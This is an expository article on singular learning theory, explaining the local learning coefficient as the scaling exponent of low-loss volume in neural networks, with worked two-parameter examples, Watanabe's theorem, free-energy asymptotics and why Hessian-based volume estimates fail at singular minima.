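# Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient: measuring the volume of low-loss regions in neural networks

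## Parameters, loss and why volume matters

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded the field around 2000, using tools from algebraic geometry. Since about 2020, researchers in deep learning and AI safety have used it to measure how complex a trained network is. Their main measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Nearby parameter settings that perform almost as well as the trained network form a region, and the LLC measures how fast the volume of that region shrinks as the allowed gap in performance narrows.

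### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Most of them are weights, which multiply a signal as it passes from one unit of the network to the next. The number of parameters, d, is two in the smallest examples below and billions in a large language model. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so every version of a network with a given layout is a point w in a *parameter space* W, and training moves that point.

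The loss determines which way it moves. For an input x, a network with parameters w assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each possible output y; a language model, for instance, assigns one to every possible next word. The loss on a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the output that actually occurred. It is zero if the network was certain and right, and large if the network gave the true output little chance. The average over the n examples in hand is the training loss:

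L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The population loss, L(w), is the same average taken over the whole distribution the examples came from. Computing it exactly would take unlimited data, so nobody can do it. Still, the theory is about the geometry of this loss, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet stresses in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP.

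A minimum is a point w₀ with no lower loss nearby. Gradient descent, the standard training method, looks for one by taking many small steps in the direction that lowers the training loss. Low training loss alone does not determine which network training produces. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) cites two results of Zhang and colleagues. Large networks reach zero training error even on random labels, and a two-layer network with only 2n + k parameters can fit any labelling of n points in k dimensions. So a large network has many settings that fit its training examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs, and distinguishing them requires some property other than the loss.

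### Volume and bits

One way to describe a solution is by the volume of the low-loss region around it. Let w₀ be a minimum of the loss L, and let B be a ball around w₀ small enough that no point in B has a lower loss. The tolerance ε is how much extra loss still counts as low. The low-loss region is the set of points in B with L(w) − L(w₀) < ε, and V(ε) is its volume. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) starts from this definition.

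Volume matters because it translates into information. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave a procedure for counting the bits. Suppose a weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the network still works if the weight is within 1/8 of its trained value. Cut the interval in half, write down a 1 or a 0 according to which half contains the weight, keep that half, and repeat until the remaining piece lies inside the permitted range. Four cuts always suffice, because the piece is then only 1/8 wide. If the weight had to be right to within 1/64, it could take seven. With many weights the counts add up, and a sum of logarithms of widths is the logarithm of a volume. Hence the number of bits needed to specify the low-loss region inside the ball is

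−log₂ ( V(ε) / Vol(B) )

A region that fills 1/1,024 of the ball costs ten bits, and one half that size costs eleven.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that a random draw from the initialisation distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, would behave like the trained model. They counted a draw as behaving like the trained model if the average divergence between the two networks' predictions was within 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm). The estimated chance was about one in 10 to the power 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true number of bits is probably lower.

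The usual reason to prefer a solution that takes fewer bits is the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total message, made up of a description of the model and a description of the data that uses the model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) works this out for singular models. Its code describes the model with a message of length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), so a solution with more volume has a shorter description. A looser tolerance ε shortens the description of the model but lengthens the description of the data, because the model sent is a poorer match. The best compromise with n examples is a tolerance of order 1/n. A short description doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data, but it gives a reason to expect them.

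Volume also matters in Bayesian statistics. The prior is a probability density over parameter space that states how plausible each setting is before any data. Multiplying it by exp(−nL_n(w)), the probability that the setting gave to the observed outputs, and rescaling the result so that it integrates to one gives the posterior. The posterior probability of a region adds up contributions from all its points, so it can be high because the points fit well or because there are many of them. For example, two regions under a uniform prior might each have constant loss, with the first 1,000 times larger than the second but its loss 0.001 higher. They are equally probable when e^(0.001n) = 1,000, at roughly 6,900 examples. The larger region is more probable until then, after which the better-fitting one is.

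Gradient descent does not compute a posterior. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the speaker uses Bayesian learning as an idealised model of gradient descent and concedes that this leaves a gap between the two. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

### Regular and singular models

The smallest network that shows what is special about neural networks has one unit and two weights:

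f(x) = v · max(0, ux)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the network v · max(0, ux), with u = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. Doubling u to 4 and halving v to 1.5 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. The same holds for any positive factor in place of 2, so all the points on the curve uv = 6 with u positive give the same function and therefore the same loss.

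This can make the volume of a low-loss region infinite. Near the curve, the points with uv between 6 − δ and 6 + δ form a strip whose height at u is 2δ/u. Between u = 1 and u = U the strip has area 2δ ln U, which grows without limit as U does. More generally, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume at every tolerance, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. By this measure all minima are equally flat. The ball in Lau and colleagues' definition keeps the volume finite by cutting off the strip. Scherlis and Belrose instead weight parameter space by the initialisation distribution, so that the total volume is one. They needed a remedy like this in practice because several pixels are always blank in a set of digit images they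 used, and the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the loss.

Statisticians call a model *regular* if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite at every parameter. The entries of that matrix are

I_ij = E[ ∂_i log p(y|x,w) · ∂_j log p(y|x,w) ]

The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters, and "positive definite" means that a small step in any direction changes them. A model that fails either condition is *singular*. The two-weight unit fails both. Under squared-error loss, its Fisher matrix at u = 2, v = 3 is a constant times the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), whose determinant is 36 − 36 = 0. The direction without effect is (2, −3), which follows the curve uv = 6 at that point. *Deep Learning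 is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) states that the matrix is degenerate in the same way for feedforward ReLU networks generally, at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Singularity in this sense is a property of the map from parameters to predictions, and as *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out, its definition involves no learning, Bayesian or otherwise.

If rescaling were the only source of degeneracy, one could remove it by fixing the size of u. Murfet grants this in the AXRP interview, where he calls such symmetries boring. He is interested in how the kind of degeneracy differs from one part of parameter space to another, which the two-weight unit already shows. Suppose that the function to learn is zero everywhere. The best parameters are now those with u = 0 or v = 0, two lines that cross at the origin. At most points on the lines, only one direction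 is free. At the crossing, one can move along either line, but changing both weights at once raises the loss. The loss near the crossing behaves like u²v², so it has no curvature at the crossing in any direction. The low-loss region has a different shape than before because the data changed, even though the network is the same.

### From flat minima to the local learning coefficient

The idea that solutions occupying a large region of weight space are better is older than singular learning theory. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space with nearly constant error, and they built a training method that searches for one. In each of ten paired runs on a small noisy classification task, their networks had a lower test error than conventionally trained ones. Watanabe, coming from statistics, worked out how Bayesian learning behaves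 when the best parameters form a set with singular points. He did this in a conference paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, and a longer article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). In his summary for the *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, he already wrote that prediction accuracy follows from the "dimension" of the volume of parameters whose divergence from the truth stays below a given value. His book *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory* (2009) set out the whole theory. It was still little used in deep learning in 2020, when Murfet, Wei and colleagues argued that deep networks are singular models and need it. Watanabe's coefficient describes the entire parameter space, but training produces one particular network. Lau and colleagues defined a version for the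 neighbourhood of a single minimum, along with a way to estimate it in large networks. They first posted the work in 2023, and it appeared in the AISTATS proceedings in 2025.

That local version is the LLC, written λ. For very small tolerances, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving the tolerance requires about λ more bits. In a regular model λ is d/2, and in a singular one it can be much smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the now standard interpretation of λ. When λ is large, slightly changing the parameters is likely to raise the loss appreciably. A small λ means that many nearby settings do nearly as well, and the solution counts as simpler.

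The exponent λ describes how the volume scales only for very small tolerances. For example, the loss u² + v²/1,000,000, with both parameters between −1 and 1, has a single minimum with ordinary curvature in both directions, so λ = 2/2 = 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, though, v can take any value in its range because it adds at most one millionth to the loss. Halving the tolerance then shrinks the region by a factor of about √2, as if the exponent were 1/2 and the model had one parameter. The region scales with the true exponent only at tolerances of one millionth or less, where it is a complete ellipse whose area is proportional to the tolerance.

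A trained network may be in a similar position. It has seen only n examples, which justify a tolerance no finer than order 1/n, and a computer stores its weights to a limited number of digits. Scherlis and Belrose study the volume itself, over the full range of tolerances, rather than its exponent in the limit. The LessWrong post *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* goes further, arguing that even in a clean singular model, where the limit is well understood, the limit describes the model only once the amount of data is roughly exponential in the model's size. On that view, the numbers researchers measure in practice are real and informative but mostly reflect something other than the geometry of a singularity. Watanabe's theorems are not in dispute, but it is still an open question what we can learn about a network at finite tolerance from an exponent defined in the limit of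 zero tolerance.

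## The theorem on how low-loss volume shrinks

The LLC rests on a theorem about volume. Suppose the loss L is analytic near a minimum w₀, meaning that around each point it equals its own power series. Let B be a small closed ball around w₀ that contains no point of lower loss. Then there are a positive rational number λ, a whole number m between 1 and d, and a constant c > 0 such that, as ε goes to zero,

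V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one, and logarithms without a marked base are natural. Lau and colleagues define the LLC at w₀ as this λ and call m the local multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, leaving a power law. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the definition amounts to Watanabe's learning coefficient with the parameter space restricted to the ball. Weighting the volume by a prior density that is positive at w₀ changes c but not λ or m.

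Both conditions are needed. Without a bounded region, the volume can be infinite, as it was for the strip along uv = 6. David Kewei Lin's *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* gives another example, the function xy on a whole quadrant, where the area with xy < t is infinite for every positive t. Without analyticity, a loss can be so flat that no exponent fits. The function e^(−1/x²), set to zero at x = 0, is smooth but not analytic there. It stays below ε on an interval of width 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε.

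Networks built from analytic functions such as tanh meet the analyticity condition under mild assumptions on the data. ReLU networks may not meet it, because max(0, x) has a kink at zero. The explanatory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls an extension to non-analytic losses likely under suitable hypotheses, but does not prove it.

### Three areas

With two parameters, V(ε) is an area, and simple cases can be worked out by hand. The simplest loss is the bowl x² + y². It is below ε inside a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

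For the loss x²y⁴, take the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Using a square instead of a ball changes only the constant c. By symmetry it is enough to find the area in the quarter where x and y are positive and multiply by four. There, x²y⁴ < ε means x < √ε/y². If y is below ε^(1/4), this bound is above 1, so every x in the quarter qualifies, which gives an area of ε^(1/4). For larger y, the area is

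∫ √ε/y² dy from ε^(1/4) to 1 = ε^(1/4) − √ε

The quarter therefore has area 2ε^(1/4) − √ε, and the square has 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. As ε shrinks, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

The loss a²b² on the same square works the same way up to the last integral. In the positive quarter the condition is b < √ε/a. Values of a below √ε give an area of √ε, and the rest give

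∫ √ε/a da from √ε to 1 = ½ √ε log(1/ε)

Over the whole square the area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The logarithm appears because the region has equal area at every scale. Between a = 1/2 and a = 1, the strip under the curve has area √ε log 2. Between a = 1/4 and a = 1/2, the strip is half as long and twice as high, so its area is the same. This halving can continue until a reaches √ε, and the number of halvings grows like log(1/ε). For x²y⁴, the area of the piece doubles each time y halves, so nearly all the area lies close to the x-axis and no logarithm appears.

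| Loss | Area where loss < ε | λ | m | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| a²b² | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |
| x²y⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 0.080 |

The square has area 4, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the loss x²y⁴ is low on more than half of it, while the bowl's loss is low on less than one per cent of it.

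When the function to learn is zero, the two-weight unit has loss a²b² near the point where its two lines of minima cross. Elsewhere on these lines, only one direction raises the loss, so the low-loss region is a band of width proportional to √ε, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The crossing therefore has the same exponent λ as the other minima, and its extra degeneracy affects only the multiplicity m.

### Why the law holds

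For a product of powers, λ can be calculated from the powers. In x²y⁴, the factor x² is below ε on an interval of width proportional to ε^(1/2), and y⁴ is below ε on an interval of width proportional to ε^(1/4). The area where x²y⁴ is below ε scales with the smaller exponent, so λ = 1/4. In a²b², both factors give the exponent 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm.

Most losses are not products of powers, but a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss into one. Hironaka proved this in 1964, in a theorem called resolution of singularities. For example, take the bowl x² + y². In the part of the plane where |y| ≤ |x|, put x = u and y = uv, so the loss becomes u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² lies between 1 and 2, so it affects only the constant, leaving the power u². The substitution also changes areas, so a small rectangle with sides du and dv in the new coordinates covers an area of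 |u| du dv in the old ones. Adding up this area over |u| < √ε gives a total proportional to ε, as expected. The part where |y| > |x| works the same way with x and y exchanged.

A less obvious case is the loss (y² − x³)², whose minima form a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. For positive x, substituting x = s² and y = s³t turns the loss into s¹²(t² − 1)² and the area element into 2s⁴ ds dt. The factor s¹² gives the candidate exponent 5/12, because integrating s⁴ up to s = ε^(1/12) gives an area proportional to ε^(5/12). Near t = 1 and t = −1, which correspond to the two arms of the curve, the loss has an ordinary squared factor, which gives the candidate 1/2. The rest of the plane gives nothing smaller than 5/12, so λ is 5/12 at the cusp and 1/2 on the arms.

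The general proof has the same structure. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, sets it out for any number of parameters. Hironaka's theorem supplies a map w = g(u) and finitely many coordinate patches. In each patch

L(g(u)) − L(w₀) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

|g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|

Here |g′(u)| is the factor by which the map scales volume, b(u) is positive, and the k's and h's are nonnegative integers. The argument has three steps.

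1. On its own, a coordinate u_j contributes the integral of u_j^(h_j) over the values with u_j^(2k_j) < ε. That integral is proportional to ε to the power (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), which is the coordinate's candidate exponent. If k_j is zero the coordinate doesn't affect the loss, and its candidate counts as infinite.
2. Within a patch, the smallest candidate sets the exponent. If several coordinates tie for the smallest, the volume gains a factor of log(1/ε) for each one beyond the first.
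3. The total volume is a sum over the patches, and for small enough ε the patch with the smallest exponent contributes nearly all of it. If patches share that exponent, the ones with the most ties dominate.

So λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach it within a single patch. Compactness also guarantees that finitely many patches are enough.

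The map g is not unique, but λ does not depend on which map one picks, because one can measure V(ε) without any map. Any two choices of g must give the same volume, so they must agree on the exponent and on the power of the logarithm. *Divisorial persistent homology and volume asymptotics of complex pairs* (2026) makes this argument for complex-valued functions.

Watanabe originally defined λ by a different route, through the zeta function

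ζ(z) = ∫_B (L(w) − L(w₀))^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density. The integral converges when z is positive, and one can extend the resulting function to the whole complex plane apart from certain points, called poles, where it blows up. The poles all lie at negative rational numbers. The one nearest zero is at −λ, and its order is m. For the loss a²b² on the square with φ = 1, the integral is 4/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order two at z = −1/2. For x²y⁴ it is 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), and the pole nearest zero is at −1/4.

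The two definitions agree because the zeta function is an integral transform of the volume. Shaowei Lin (2010) explains in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that grouping the points of B by their excess loss t turns the integral into ∫ t^z V′(t) dt, the Mellin transform of V′. Inverting the transform turns each pole into a term in the formula for the volume. The largest pole gives the leading term, and the others give smaller corrections, such as the −4√ε in the area for x²y⁴.

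This part of the theory is older than its use in statistics. Grulha (2026), in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*, traces such expansions to Atiyah, Varchenko and Igusa. Grulha also warns that the exponent for real parameters can differ from its better-studied complex counterpart, even after adjusting for a factor of two between conventions, so one can't just take λ from the complex literature. Resolving singularities by hand is practical only for small or very regular models, and researchers have exact exponents for only a few families of networks.

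### Which values the exponent can take

The exponent λ is rational because (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is a ratio of whole numbers. It need not be a multiple of 1/2, as the values 1/4 and 5/12 show, so *DSLT 1* describes λ as measuring an effective dimension, which can be fractional. With d parameters and ordinary curvature in every direction, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If some directions are completely free and the others have ordinary curvature, λ is half the number of curved directions.

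At an interior minimum, λ cannot exceed d/2. The slope of the loss is zero there, so close to w₀ the excess loss is at most some constant C times the squared distance from w₀. The low-loss region therefore contains the ball of radius √(ε/C) around w₀. The volume of this ball is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the region's volume can't shrink faster than that.

The argument fails at the edge of the parameter space, because the slope of the loss need not be zero there. For example, the loss x on the interval from 0 to 1 has its minimum at 0, and the low-loss region has length ε, so λ = 1 although d/2 = 1/2. The exponent also depends on the shape of the boundary. Shaowei Lin calculates that the exponent for xy² near the corner of a wedge is 2/3 if the wedge is 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 if it is 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Such corners arise when statisticians compare models, since a simple model often lies on the boundary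 of a more complex one.

The bound can also fail if the prior is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that this is true of Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics that is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. With that prior, λ in a singular model is at least d/2. Ordinary volume corresponds to a uniform prior, which doesn't cause this failure.

Some rules make λ easier to compute. If a loss is the sum of two parts that depend on separate parameters, its λ is the sum of theirs. If it is the product of two such parts, its λ is the smaller of the two. If one loss always lies between two positive constant multiples of another, both have the same λ and m, so one can replace a complicated loss with a simpler one of the same order. Over a region with several minima, λ is the smallest of the local values. For instance, the loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has λ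 = 1/2 at w = −1 and λ = 1/4 at w = 1, so λ = 1/4 for a line segment containing both points.

### Changes of coordinates

Rescaling a network's weights can change the volume of the low-loss region, but λ and m stay the same.

Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under a change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. On a small closed ball, such a change stretches volume by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂, so the volume in the new coordinates lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). Constant factors don't alter the powers of ε and its logarithm, which λ and m determine. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) describes the same invariance for analytic changes of coordinates at interior points, where the stretching factor becomes part of the prior.

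For example, measuring v in units of 1,000 turns the loss u² + v²/1,000,000 into the bowl, so λ must be 1. At a very small tolerance, the low-loss area is 1,000 times the bowl's, but this difference affects only c. Because of its invariance, λ measures how a valley's width scales with the tolerance, but not how wide the valley is.

The two-weight unit shows how to use this. Suppose the best parameters lie on the curve uv = 6, and the loss near u = 2, v = 3 is proportional to (uv − 6)². Take s = uv − 6 and t = u as new coordinates. The change has a smooth inverse near that point, and the loss becomes proportional to s². The loss has ordinary curvature along s and is constant along t, so λ = 1/2 at every point of the curve with u positive. At these minima, the two-weight network has the effective dimension of a one-weight model.

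A change of variables can change λ if its inverse is not smooth. For example, suppose a network's weight w is replaced by s³. The new network can compute the same functions, but the loss w² becomes s⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The substitution x = u, y = uv also lacks a smooth inverse, because it maps the whole line u = 0 to the origin. The h's in the formula for λ account for how much this map shrinks volume.

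λ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, and the same function can have different exponents in different models. Responding in part to a 2023 critique by Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the true function is f₂, the squared error near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If the true function is f₁, the squared error near w = 1 is proportional to (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution by this measure. They consider the example contrived and suspect, but have not proved, that λ tracks a less model-dependent kind of simplicity in real networks.

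### The exponent in bits

Under the volume law, halving the tolerance raises the number of bits needed to specify the low-loss region by

λ − (m − 1) log₂(1 + log 2 / log(1/ε))

The second term is zero when m = 1 and otherwise goes to zero as ε does, so at small tolerances each halving of the tolerance adds about λ bits. For the bowl, it adds exactly one bit. For x²y⁴, the increase approaches a quarter of a bit, so one extra bit allows a tolerance 16 times finer. In a regular model with a million parameters, each halving adds 500,000 bits, because it narrows the permitted range of every parameter by a factor of √2, and each narrowing adds half a bit.

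When the multiplicity is above one, the number of bits for a single halving of the tolerance, log₂(V(ε)/V(ε/2)), approaches λ slowly. For a²b², halving the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00005 shrinks the area from 0.224 to 0.168, which is 0.41 bits instead of the limiting 0.5. *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory* lists the limit of such ratios among several equivalent definitions of λ.

### Free energy

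The volume law matters for learning because it determines how much posterior probability a region receives. The local free energy of the ball B is

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the region's share of the posterior before rescaling, so a region with lower free energy has higher posterior probability. For large n,

F_n(B) ≈ n L_n(w₀) + λ log n

The term nL_n(w₀) measures how badly the best point in the region fits the data, and λ log n is a penalty for how little low-loss volume surrounds that point.

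To see where the penalty comes from, suppose that the training loss equals the population loss. Factoring exp(−nL(w₀)) out of the integral leaves each point contributing exp(−n × excess loss). This is close to 1 when the excess loss is far below 1/n and close to 0 when it is far above 1/n, so the integral is roughly the volume V(1/n), up to a constant factor. Minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n plus smaller terms. With V(ε) = cε^λ and a uniform prior, the integral is close to cΓ(λ + 1)n^(−λ) for large n, where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions. For the bowl this gives π/n, the usual value of a Gaussian integral.

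So n examples correspond to a tolerance of order 1/n, as in the minimum description length argument. Doubling the data halves the tolerance and raises the penalty by λ bits. However, the factor multiplying 1/n can be large. In the same calculation, a point drawn from the posterior has an average excess loss of λ/n, which is thousands of times larger than 1/n for a network whose λ is in the thousands.

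The training loss fluctuates around the population loss, so Watanabe had to show that the formula still holds despite the fluctuations. Let K be the excess population loss at a point. Then n times the excess training loss is nK − √(nK) · ξ, where ξ is a random quantity of order 1. Where nK is about 1, both terms are about 1, so the noise multiplies the integral by a random factor that stays bounded as n grows. But the formula for ξ gives 0/0 wherever K is zero, which in a singular model can be a whole curve or surface. In the coordinates given by resolution of singularities, the factors that cause the 0/0 cancel, and ξ is well defined everywhere.

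This step needs another condition, called relatively finite variance. Roughly, the mean square of the log-ratio between the predictions at w₀ and at w must be at most a constant times the log-ratio's mean, and all the best parameters must make the same predictions. The condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and also in the regular case. Otherwise it can fail, and then the free energy can behave differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

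In a regular model λ = d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models that adds a penalty of ½ log n for every parameter. The penalty is smaller in the singular version. Watanabe also finds that the loss of Bayesian predictions exceeds the lowest attainable loss by about λ/n on average. This is because the average loss on a new example equals the average increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. The result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to those of a single trained network.

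### A choice between two minima

Suppose a network's loss has two minima, A and B. The training loss at A is lower by 0.001, but λ is higher there by 20. By the formula, the difference in free energy between the regions around them is

F(A) − F(B) = −0.001n + 20 log n

When this is positive, B has the higher posterior probability. At 10,000 examples, the loss term favours A by 10 and the volume term favours B by 184, so nearly all the probability is at B. The two terms balance when n = 20,000 log n, at about 248,000 examples. Beyond that, A has the higher probability.

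At 240,000 examples the odds are about 2,400 to 1 in favour of B, and at 260,000 they are about 41,000 to 1 in favour of A, although the minima themselves have not changed. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the penalty only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the minimum with the lower loss always becomes more probable, and a difference in λ can only delay this. If the two minima had exactly the same loss, the one with the smaller λ would gain probability indefinitely as n grew. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on shaping what networks learn through their training data, relies on this when it treats λ as determining which of several equally good solutions the posterior favours.

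The formula leaves out several terms. The full expansion is

F_n(B) = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as n grows. At 248,000 examples, log log n is about 2.5, so a difference of one in multiplicity would move the crossover by fewer than 3,000 examples. The bounded term contains the constant c, the prior density near the minimum, the factor Γ(λ + 1) and the effect of the noise. It can be much larger. A difference of 20 in λ is what 40 extra directions with ordinary curvature would produce. If the region around A were ten times wider than assumed in each of 40 directions, c would be 10⁴⁰ times larger there, and the crossover would come at about 146,000 examples. The theorem guarantees that such terms eventually become negligible beside λ log n, but not that they are negligible for the amount of data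 a real network has seen.

The example also holds the gap in training loss fixed as n grows. In practice, the gap is an average over the examples, so it fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n. If the difference between the two networks' losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap at 248,000 examples fluctuates by about 0.0002, a fifth of its size. This shifts the free energy by about 50, enough to move the crossover by tens of thousands of examples.

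## Why Hessian eigenvalues give a different answer

A more familiar way to estimate the volume of a low-loss region uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive at a minimum, they determine the volume at small tolerances. In a singular model, some eigenvalues are usually zero, and the volume then depends on features of the loss that second derivatives don't capture.

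### The ellipsoid estimate

The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum w₀, so close to w₀ the excess loss is approximately

½ (h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + … + h_d x_d²)

Here h_i is the i-th eigenvalue and x_i is the distance moved along its eigenvector. If every h_i is positive, the region where this sum is below ε is an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/h_i) in direction i. Its volume is the product of the half-widths times v_d, the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions:

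V(ε) ≈ v_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √(det H)

The determinant det H is the product of the eigenvalues. For the bowl x² + y², both eigenvalues are 2 and the formula gives the exact volume, πε.

The exponent d/2 is the same at every such minimum, so only the determinant differs between them. It contributes ½ log₂ det H bits, so a sharper minimum requires more bits. Lau and colleagues recount that two papers from 2018 used this term, which enters the free energy as ½ log det H, to measure the flatness of networks' minima.

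Even one zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the estimated volume infinite. The actual region is finite because either the edge of the ball B or higher-order terms in the loss limit it in the flat direction, and the formula includes neither.

A common fix, called damping, is to add a small constant δ to every eigenvalue. With k zero eigenvalues, the estimated volume is then roughly proportional to δ^(−k/2), so dividing δ by 100 multiplies the volume by 10^k. For a network with 1,000 flat directions, this increases the log volume by about 3,300 bits. The choice of δ can also change which of two minima has the larger estimated volume. Suppose minimum A has eigenvalues 10,000 and 0, and minimum B has eigenvalues 1 and 1. B's estimated volume is about three times A's when δ = 0.001, but A's is about three times B's when δ = 0.00001.

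Damping is justified if δ corresponds to something real, such as a training penalty of (δ/2)‖w‖² on the size of the weights. That penalty adds δ to every eigenvalue, so the damped formula describes the penalised loss. Without such a penalty, the choice of δ is arbitrary. The same applies to an older measure, MacKay's effective dimension. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) gives it as the sum of h_i/(h_i + δ). An eigenvalue far above δ counts as nearly one parameter and an eigenvalue far below it as nearly none, so the total depends on the choice of δ.

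### The loss x² + y⁴

For the loss x² + y⁴, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so its rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) is 1. The region where the loss is at most ε extends to √ε along x and ε^(1/4) along y. Its area is about 3.5 ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. This differs from both half the number of parameters (1) and half the rank (1/2).

Damping does not help, as the areas show:

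| Tolerance ε | True area | Estimate, δ = 0.01 | Estimate, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0035 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000035 | 0.00000044 | 0.0000044 |

For any fixed δ, the damped ellipse's area scales with exponent 1, so it can match the true area at only one tolerance. With δ = 0.01, it is four times the true area at a tolerance of 0.01 and one eighth of it at 10⁻⁸. To match at every tolerance, δ would have to shrink in proportion to √ε. For x² + y⁶, it would have to shrink in proportion to ε^(2/3), so choosing δ correctly requires already knowing the higher-order terms.

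No other formula based on the Hessian can work in general either. The losses x², x² + y⁴ and x² + y⁶ all have the same Hessian at the origin, but their exponents are 1/2, 3/4 and 2/3.

### Bounds from the rank

The rank does limit λ. If the Hessian at an interior minimum has rank r, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Both sides follow from a change of coordinates that separates the curved directions from the rest. Near w₀ one can choose r coordinates u and d − r coordinates v so that the excess loss is exactly

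‖u‖² + R(v)

where R is never negative and has zero value, slope and Hessian at the minimum. This is the splitting lemma, which Muta and Imaizumi use to give a rigorous proof of the lower bound. The change of coordinates is smooth with a smooth inverse, so it leaves λ alone. Dropping R(v) can only lower the loss, which enlarges the low-loss region. The enlarged region has a volume proportional to ε^(r/2), so the true volume shrinks at least that fast and λ is at least r/2. Higher-order terms cannot cancel curvature that is already there.

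The upper bound depends on the lowest-order terms of R. These cannot be cubic, because a cubic term changes sign when v does, which would make R negative on one side of the minimum. So R(v) is at most C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C, and the low-loss region contains every nearby point with ‖u‖² < ε/2 and C‖v‖⁴ < ε/2. These points fill a volume proportional to ε^(r/2) · ε^((d−r)/4), so the volume of the whole region cannot shrink faster than that. The loss x² + y⁴ attains the bound, since 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

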